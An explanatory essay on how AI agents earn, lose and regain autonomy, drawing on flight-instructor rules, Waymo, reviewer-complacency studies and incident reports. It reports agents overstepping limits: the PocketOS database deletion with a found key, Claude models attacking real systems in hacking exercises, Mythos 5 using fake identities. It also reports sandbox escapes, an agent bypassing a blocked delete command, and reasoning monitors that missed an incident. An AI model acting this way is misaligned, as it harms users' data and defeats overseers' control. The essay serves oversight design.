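Alphabet's Waymo has much better evidence that its cars are safe. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) counts Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 on trips with no human driver. It compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same cities (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin). The study went through peer review at the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*.

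Per mile driven, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. At intersections, they had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles that caused injuries.

Waymo employees wrote the paper, but some of its data is easier to check than Doctronic's. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, and anyone can download the reports. A crash with an injury is also a clearer result than a doctor's opinion that a renewal was appropriate.

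Human crash rates are less certain because people don't report every minor crash to the police, and researchers must estimate the rest. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a self-driving car can be safer than average without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver. The average is still the right comparison for judging whether replacing ordinary traffic with Waymo's cars would reduce injuries.

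The study can't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 56.7 million miles of driving would lead to about 0.6 deaths, so even zero deaths would prove little. The total also combines results from all the software versions Waymo used during those years, while its service area was expanding.

A good average safety record can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025, school officials in Austin reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled its software to fix the problem. Cars rarely encounter a stopped school bus, and no child had been hurt, so the fault would barely have shown in the injury figures.

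### How both systems compare with Canada's

| | Canada, Class 4 to 3 | Utah's Doctronic pilot | California's driverless permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the work | Examiners who test the students | Doctronic's doctors at first, with an independent review since | The company, which must convince the DMV |
| What counts as a failure | A student fails the flight test | No fixed definition; doctors' disagreements, complaints and harm to patients all go to the state | No fixed number of crashes; an unreasonable risk to the public can end a permit |
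| What an upgrade depends on | A count of good results | A count of patients and officials' judgement | The company's evidence and officials' judgement, with a minimum mileage under the 2025 proposal |
| Who can see the results | Transport Canada | The state, which publishes summaries | The DMV, which publishes collision reports |

Canada counts successes, while Utah's 250 patients and California's proposed 50,000 miles measure only the amount of work, which a bad agent can complete as easily as a good one. A minimum amount of work is still useful because it stops anyone from ending supervision after a lucky first week, but someone then has to decide whether the work was good enough. Officials make that decision in both states, and they have published no threshold for it.

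Canada can use a simpler rule because it already had a good test of the outcome. Independent examiners ran flight tests for another purpose, and every student pilot had to take one. Utah has no equivalent test of whether a renewal was right. The closest substitute would be to follow patients for some months, through hospital and pharmacy records that Doctronic doesn't control, and compare them with similar patients who renewed through a doctor. For driving, crash reports already provide some of this evidence, which is why the public knows much more about Waymo's safety than about Doctronic's.

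Discretion does help when regulators get evidence they didn't expect. Counting successful renewals would not have led Utah to remove flecainide, and a mileage threshold would not have stopped Cruise. A regulator could keep that discretion and still publish, in advance, a minimum result that a system must reach before it can be upgraded. Officials could still refuse to upgrade a system that had reached it. Canada's instructor system works partly this way, since Denise needs her three passes but a poor flight test record can still hold her back.

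## How well people supervise AI agents

Denise's upgrade depends on flight tests that an outside examiner marks. Most companies have nothing like that for an AI agent, so its record consists of whatever their own reviewers noticed. A low number of corrections can mean that the agent is good or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. If the reviewer never objects to correct work, then

recorded error rate = true error rate × share of errors the reviewer catches

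Suppose two agents each process 1,000 refunds. One makes two mistakes and its reviewer catches both, while the other makes 20 and its reviewer catches only two. Both agents have two corrections on record, so a rule that promotes agents for low correction rates would promote both. The high rate at which doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI in Utah could also reflect mistakes the doctors missed.

### Complacency with automation

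Psychologists studied how people supervise automation in cockpits and control rooms long before there were AI agents. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation complacency, in which people watch an automated system too little to notice its failures. It happens when other work competes for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't overcome it.

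In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people did two manual tasks in a flight simulation while an automated system monitored the gauges. After about 20 minutes, people noticed far fewer of the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only job, they did well with either system. Having a reviewer who also has other work supervise an agent with constant reliability is therefore close to the worst case for noticing failures.

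People may also accept a machine's wrong answer when they are looking directly at it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The radiologists saw only ten correct suggestions, meant to build their confidence, before a set of 40 that included 12 wrong ones. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Part of each gap comes from no longer having a correct suggestion to help, and the suggestions were wrong unusually often.

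Teaching people about AI doesn't fully protect them from its bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Physicians offered advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those offered advice without them.

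### Experiments on reviewing agents' work

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of people supervising an agent. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, traditionally asked the user's permission before running most commands. In the study, 1,053 paid testers used it for coding, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

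The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automated check. The drop over a session may be partly because people who click quickly reach more of the later requests. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that a clean record from such reviewers would mean very little.

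Showing reviewers more of what the agent did may not help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking agents' work. People given a long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that chose review tools by how confident reviewers felt could therefore pick one that doesn't make them more accurate.

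Reviewers also need to know the work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up that information from the same measurements it then used for its predictions, so its reported accuracy of above 90% was meaningless. Of the 15 participants who handed in a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their work. People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to hand in something invalid. Experts more often broke the task down and questioned the agent's output. The study is small, but it supports Canada's rule that only a Class 1 or 2 instructor may supervise a new instructor.

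### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee agents in their own work. Anthropic has published some of the best data on this.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove users are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Users see a plan before the work starts, and it describes something they have an opinion about. Permission requests arrive by the dozen during the work, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking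 about shell commands.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how this changes with experience. Newer users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

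Anthropic interprets the data to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for problems. That is plausible, but the data doesn't show how many problems they miss. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the change may also come from users dropping out, because people who distrust the agent are unlikely to reach 750 sessions. Switching to automatic approval is much like an instructor's upgrade from Class 4 to Class 3, except that the user needs no minimum record and nobody has to countersign.

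### When output doubles

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

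The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews grew from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers also weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse, though one could also conclude that much of the old reviewing had been unnecessary. Someone reverts a change only after noticing a fault, tracing it to that change and deciding to undo it instead of repairing it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does working code that nobody will understand next year. The share of pull requests that are reverted can also fall while the number of reverts rises. Reverts per developer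 grew 1.4-fold, but pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. The decline could reflect cleaner code rather than tired reviewers.

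### A few substantial checks

Canada's supervising instructors approve each student's training plan and then make a few direct checks, each for a specific purpose, instead of approving every lesson. For an agent, the closest equivalents are approving its plan, inspecting a finished piece of work, and approving any action that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, appear irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions would need about eight such approvals. The estimate relies on Claude's classifications, though, and a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it.

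The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how many tasks they review and how long each review takes. Suppose an agent processes 2,000 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 20 errors a day. Suppose also that each reviewer can spend six hours a day on reviews, and that careful reviewers catch 90% of the errors they see while hurried ones catch 13.6%, the same rate as Anthropic's testers.

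| Method | Time per refund | Reviewers needed | Errors caught per day | Error rate on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of every refund | 12 minutes | 67 | 18 | 0.9% |
| Quick approval of every refund | 30 seconds | 3 | 2.7 | 0.14% |
| Careful review of a random 5% | 12 minutes | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9% |

Quick approval stops three times as many errors as the sample does, but the company learns from sampling roughly how good the agent is. With quick approval, the company would believe the agent was seven times better than it is, and might upgrade it as a result.

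The same four people can do better by checking riskier refunds more often. Each day they could check all 40 refunds above $500 before payment, and a random 60 of the other 1,960. Suppose that after 20 days they have found 24 errors in 800 large refunds and six in 1,200 small ones. That is 30 errors in 2,000 checks, or 1.5%, but this overstates the error rate for all refunds because they checked a much larger share of the large ones. If the 0.5% error rate in the sample of small refunds holds for all 39,200 of them, they contain about 196 errors. Adding the 24 from large refunds gives 220 in 40,000, or 0.55%. The company could then consider checking fewer small refunds, where the error rate is probably below about 1%, while still checking every large one.

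### Measuring the reviewers

The table assumes that the company knows how many errors its reviewers catch. It can find out by planting known errors in the work and counting how many the reviewers report. Airport security services do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. A planted refund must never be paid, and it shouldn't count against the agent.

*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could catch errors in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers made some of the ratings wrong on purpose. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a company that tests its reviewers only with large errors will overestimate how well they catch errors in general.

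False alarms complicate an agent's record. If e is the agent's true error rate, h is the share of errors that reviewers catch and f is the share of correct work they object to, then

correction rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

With the experts' figures, a perfect agent would have a correction rate of 10%. An agent with 5% errors would have 11.7%, and one with 20% errors would have 16.8%. The true error rate quadruples, but the correction rate rises by less than half. A company that has measured h and f can work backwards:

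e = (correction rate − f) ÷ (h − f)

None of these studies shows that routinely planting errors makes reviewers more attentive, so for now the reason to do it is to measure their attention. Measuring it precisely requires many planted errors, because a reviewer who catches 16 out of 20 could still have a true catch rate as low as 60%.

A blind second review, in which another person checks the same work without seeing the first verdict, can also reveal missed errors. If the two reviewers' catches are independent, then

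total errors ≈ errors A found × errors B found ÷ errors both found

Anthropic's experiment can be used to check this formula, because its automated reviewer judged the same commands as the testers and the number of dangerous commands is known. The testers caught 143, the AI caught 937, and 137 were caught by both. From these counts, the formula estimates 978 dangerous commands, which would mean that the testers and the AI together missed about 35. There were actually 1,053, and they missed 110. The estimate is too low because the commands the AI missed were also harder for people to catch. A company should therefore treat the result as a minimum.

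### AI systems as supervisors

In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. This gives an AI system part of the job of a Class 2 instructor, who may supervise beginners. The catch rates strongly support the change, since the AI caught 89% of the dangerous commands and the testers caught 13.6%. Adding the testers' review to the AI's would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

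The AI reviewer's results on real mistakes are less certain. In the earlier post, Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, and with so few cases the true rate could be above 25%. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who is paying attention is well placed to catch that kind of error. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

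AI reviewers also differ widely in how many errors they catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together the systems caught 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

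An AI reviewer can also skip checks when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts containing financial figures and could look up the originals. When it was told the error rate was 2%, it checked nothing in three out of four cases. With nine lookups, it caught every planted error. A company can solve this problem more easily with software than with people, by requiring the lookups instead of making them optional.

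An AI system's skill at processing refunds is only indirect evidence that it can spot wrong ones, just as Denise's success with student pilots isn't enough to make her a Class 2 instructor. Before the system supervises a refund agent, it should catch planted errors of each important kind, including missing information, when errors are as rare as they will be in practice. It should also approve correct refunds. The company should check that the supervisor doesn't miss the same cases as the agent, which is a particular risk if both run on the same model. The company needs to repeat these tests when either system's configuration changes.

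The company could also grant the authority in two steps. At first, the AI could only block refunds or send them to a person, so its mistakes would mostly cause delays. Later, it could approve some refunds alone. People would keep checking a random sample of those approvals, because checking only the blocked refunds would not reveal the ones it had wrongly approved.

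## When autonomy should be withdrawn or earned again

When a random check of an agent's unsupervised work turns up a serious mistake, the company has to decide whether the agent's good record still justifies its autonomy. The same question arises when someone changes the agent, or when enough time has passed that its work no longer resembles the work in the record. Canada deals with failures by following up on failed flight tests, and with the passing of time by setting expiry dates. It hardly needs a rule for changes, because an instructor can't be replaced overnight under the same name, as an agent can.

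### Who or what caused the damage

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder's account, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It searched for a key that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also gave access to live data. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't require confirmation.

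*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's account for Railway, agrees on the sequence of events but disputes Crane's complaint that Railway offered no keys with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab writes that these keys existed, though the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but couldn't undo one made through the programming interface that the agent used. Railway later recovered all the data and extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through that interface.

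Under Canada's follow-up rule, officials ask whether the instructor caused the failures. In this case, the agent and its access were both causes. A competent agent with the same key would not have deleted a volume without being asked. With a narrower key or an undo button, the same deletion would have done little harm. Railway has now made this mistake much less harmful, which is a reason to give agents more freedom there, even though the agent is no more careful than before.

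The operator was mostly responsible in a case that Nolan (2026) reported in March in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. The operator, Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, tells the story in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He had turned off Claude Code's permission checks and ignored its advice to keep a new project separate from his live site. His new laptop also lacked the file listing his existing cloud resources, so the software started creating duplicates of everything.

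While Claude was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied the old file across, and Claude unpacked it into the working folder, so the list of things to delete now described the live site. Claude suggested deleting everything on the list at once, and Grigorev agreed. This deleted the database and its visible backups, but Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy and restored it a day later.

Grigorev had told Claude not to touch the live site, but Claude proposed a command that destroyed it. Grigorev blames himself because he approved the command. But if a company treated every approved mistake as the reviewer's fault, an agent with a careless reviewer would never lose its autonomy.

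The people who assign blame often have a stake in the answer. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a dispute over an outage of one Amazon cloud service in December 2025. The Financial Times had reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Both could be right, since access controls determine what an agent can delete but don't explain why it chooses to. Amazon, which sells Kiro, didn't discuss the agent's decision in its statement.

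Replit, another supplier, accepted fault for a similar incident. In July 2025, during a freeze on all changes, its agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

### Running an incident again

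In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had described three of these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models were also at fault, because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

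Anthropic investigated three of the incidents in a way that Transport Canada can't, by restarting the models from points partway through, changing the evidence they saw and comparing what they did.

- **Claude Mythos 5** had published a harmful package in a public software repository. It kept going when Anthropic made the signs of reality clearer, and stopped only when they were unmistakable.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** knew that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it. It was much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized this.
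- **An internal research model** had stopped once it realized that the systems were real. In most of the re-runs it carried on, so its good behaviour may have been luck.

The same kind of error in the test environment exposed all three, but they need different remedies. Clearer instructions might be enough for Opus 4.7, but they weren't enough for Mythos 5.

Re-running an incident also gives better evidence than asking the agent to explain itself. After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, and Crane presents this as a confession. Anthropic now says it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. An agent's explanation can suggest where to look, but investigators shouldn't treat it as a finding.

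Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. But in the separate case from the UK AI Security Institute's July test, it found severe overreach and dishonesty, including the use of fake identities (Arghire, 2026, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*).

### When one incident is enough

Canada can count failures because a failed flight test is ordinary and the examiner is there to keep it safe. If 15% of a good instructor's students fail, about four in five good instructors will have at least one failure among their first ten students. One failure is therefore almost no evidence that an instructor is weak.

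A single mistake can justify withdrawing autonomy if a careful agent would hardly ever make it. Suppose engineers think there is a 95% chance that their agent is careful and would delete live data without permission once in 100,000 tasks, and a 5% chance that it is careless and would do so once in 1,000. If it happens once in the first 2,000 tasks, the chance that the agent is careless rises from 5% to about 42%, and few companies would leave it unsupervised at those odds.

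The amount of damage an agent did is a poor guide to whether it should lose autonomy, because damage often depends on backups. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a November 2026 case in which the professor recovered the files from Dropbox. A television production reportedly lost a finished season, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. If the key in the PocketOS case had been useless, a company that counts only damage would have recorded no problem, even though the agent would still have taken a key it wasn't given and tried to delete something without being asked.

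The company can suspend the agent first and look for the cause afterwards, as California did with Cruise's driverless permits. This would be harsh for an instructor, who could lose her income over someone else's mistake, but suspending an agent mainly causes delay.

How an agent regains autonomy depends on why the company withdrew it. If the agent's access was too broad, the company can narrow it, and the agent's record on its ordinary work still counts. If the agent behaved badly, somebody has to change it, and the changed agent needs new evidence that it can be trusted.

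A first step is to recreate the incident and see what the new version does. In Anthropic's recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real systems. Even on a hopeful reading, a 30% rate would be a weak basis for restoring an agent's autonomy.

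### A new version under an old name

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Models that share a name can therefore behave very differently.

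*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which the model gets a routine task that something outside the sandbox would help it finish. Recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but once outside, they misbehave far less often than earlier ones. Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often that it is in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

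The newer model did better here, but a company can't assume that newer models always will. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had five major updates after its launch, all under the same name. One of them, in April 2025, made the model flatter users so much that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

A change of instructions can matter as much as a change of model. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, cut how often models reached outside it by up to 96%. If an agent reached outside in 30% of cases without these measures, a 96% cut would lower that to about 1%. Someone who later shortened the instructions to save money could undo most of the gain without changing the model.

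### Testing what has changed

Returning an agent to full supervision after every change to it would be safe, but it would also discourage improvements, including security fixes. The amount of testing should depend on how much of the earlier evidence still applies after the change.

| What changed | What the old record is still good for | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of one instruction | Most tasks, if the results on past cases match | Past cases, especially those the instruction covers |
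| A new tool | Tasks where the agent still works without it | Tasks with the tool, including ones where using it would be wrong |
| Notes the agent has saved | Work it did before it wrote them | The same cases with and without the notes |
| A new model | How hard the tasks are and how good the reviewers are | Everything, followed by a supervised trial |

Running the old and new versions of an agent on the same past cases reduces the checking people have to do. Suppose two versions of a refund agent process 1,000 past refunds and disagree about the payment in 12. People need to check only those 12, because on the other 988 the new version is right or wrong wherever the old one was. If the new version is right in nine of the 12 and wrong in three, it is better overall but makes three mistakes that the old one didn't.

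The company should also run the old version twice, because an agent can give different answers to the same request. If those two runs differ on 10 refunds, 12 differences between the old and new versions are little evidence that the agent's behavior has changed. Past refunds also can't show what the new version would do with a request nobody has made yet.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on some changes before they make them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this to devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts:

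1. a description of the changes it intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again, including changes the software makes automatically as it learns. Changes outside the plan and departures from its protocol still need a new submission, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025).

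A plan for the refund agent might allow staff to update the refund policy whenever prices change. Each update would have to match or beat the approved version on the 1,000 past cases, with no payment to the wrong person. If it failed, the company would restore the earlier text. The plan would not cover a new payment tool.

Replacing the whole model would fit badly too. According to Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025), the FDA wants a limited number of changes, each specific enough to verify. Nobody can list in advance everything a new model will do differently. A company can still write the tests beforehand, which at least stops people from lowering the standard after seeing the results.

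The FDA can clear some new devices based on a comparison with a device already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before any changes made under that plan. A company should likewise compare each new version of its agent with the last one it fully approved. If it compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a drop of 0.2 percentage points each time, ten updates could make the agent two points worse without failing any comparison.

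None of this works if the supplier can replace the model without telling anyone. Before relying on an agent's record, a company needs a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of a change.

### One record for many copies

Rebuilding a record is easier for an agent than for an instructor. One instructor's three passes are no evidence about another instructor, but copies of an agent with the same configuration share a record. If a company runs 1,000 copies and checks three tasks from each, it has 3,000 results in a day, though these are weaker evidence if the copies tend to fail together. An agent that loses its autonomy on Monday because of an update might earn it back by Friday.

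But a fault also reaches every copy at once. Suppose a company's new version sends one refund in 1,000 to the wrong person, and each of the 1,000 copies handles 100 refunds a day. The company would make about 100 wrong payments on the first day. If it updated only ten copies at first, those copies would make about one that day, and reviewers could check every refund they handled.

An incident involving one copy of an agent is evidence about all the other copies. Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a type over a design defect, but when one instructor has failures, they follow up with that instructor only. For agents, how widely autonomy should be withdrawn depends on the cause of the incident. If a customer gave the agent a key with too much access, only that customer has to act. If the agent went looking for keys, every customer using that configuration has the same problem,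 and the supplier has to tell them.

### Why permission should expire

Expiry dates make sense for an agent because its work and surroundings change, even though an unmodified agent doesn't get rusty like an instructor who stops teaching. Engineers call these changes drift. Between January and June, the company with the refund agent might start selling subscriptions, its payment provider might change an error message, and fraudsters might learn which excuses work.

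The behavior of an agent that saves notes can also drift without anyone changing the agent. If a manager waives a receipt once and the agent records that as a general rule, it may keep paying without receipts for months.

Regular sampling catches some of this. Suppose reviewers check 20 random refunds a day, or 600 a month, and investigate if they find more than seven errors in a month. If the error rate stays at 0.5%, they will start a needless investigation in about 1% of months. If it rises to 2%, they will notice within a month about 91% of the time.

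Sampling is much worse at catching a problem that affects few cases. If fraudsters find a trick that always works and use it in one refund in 1,000, the company wrongly pays about 60 of its 60,000 monthly refunds. Reviewers, who check 600, have a 55% chance of missing all 60.

An expiry date helps with such problems because it makes someone check what has changed, even when every number looks normal. At renewal, the company could compare recent requests with those in the original tests, read the agent's saved notes, check which tools and permissions it has gained, and test it on current fraud attempts. Recent work should count for more than old work, as it does for a Canadian instructor who renews based on results from the previous 24 months.

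There seems to be no research on how long an agent's permission should last. Six months might suit an agent that handles ordinary refunds, and a few weeks might suit one that screens for fraud, because fraudsters adapt. Renewal can become a formality, and then the expiry date only creates false confidence. When permission lapses, the agent should go back to having its work approved instead of stopping altogether, because a complete stop would tempt managers to extend the date without a review.

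### What it takes to withdraw autonomy

A company first has to know which agent did what. Railway's system treated an agent's request to delete PocketOS's database like one from PocketOS's own scripts, because the agent was using PocketOS's key. If each agent has its own key, limited to its tasks and valid for a short time, the company can shut out one agent without locking out its staff. The key should also be tied to one configuration of the agent, so that a new version doesn't inherit the old one's access.

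Blocking particular commands is a weaker way to withdraw an agent's autonomy than removing its access. Grigorev describes a post about an agent whose delete command was blocked and which wrote a small program that did the same thing. He concludes that an agent should have no route to the live database.

The company also needs to keep logs for longer than seems necessary. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of test runs and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which was not found until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. If it had deleted transcripts after 90 days, it would never have learned of the January case.

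Logs should record what the agent did and which systems it affected, as well as its reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated.

Incident reports help other companies find similar incidents of their own. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and urged other laboratories to search their records too. Legal duties to report are patchy. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but it is aimed at deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't have to report a lost booking database.

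Public registers fill part of the gap, mostly from press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* gives both sides of the Kiro dispute but can't settle it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, lists significant data loss, although Railway later recovered the data. A duty to report would be more useful if it required a second report once the cause and the damage were clear. Canada's Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents without assigning blame, which gives people less reason to hide what happened. A similar body could do the same for AI incidents.

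Finally, somebody has to be ready to take over the agent's work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes monitoring that blocks a suspicious action, ends the task and alerts a person. Customers will still need their refunds after the agent stops, but four careful reviewers could handle only about 120 of its 2,000 refunds a day. The company has to decide beforehand which refunds can wait and whether an earlier version of the agent can take the simple ones. It should also practise the handover while nothing is wrong.

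Crane spent the day after the deletion helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, while drivers were arriving to collect their cars. They could do it only because those records were stored in places the agent hadn't reached.
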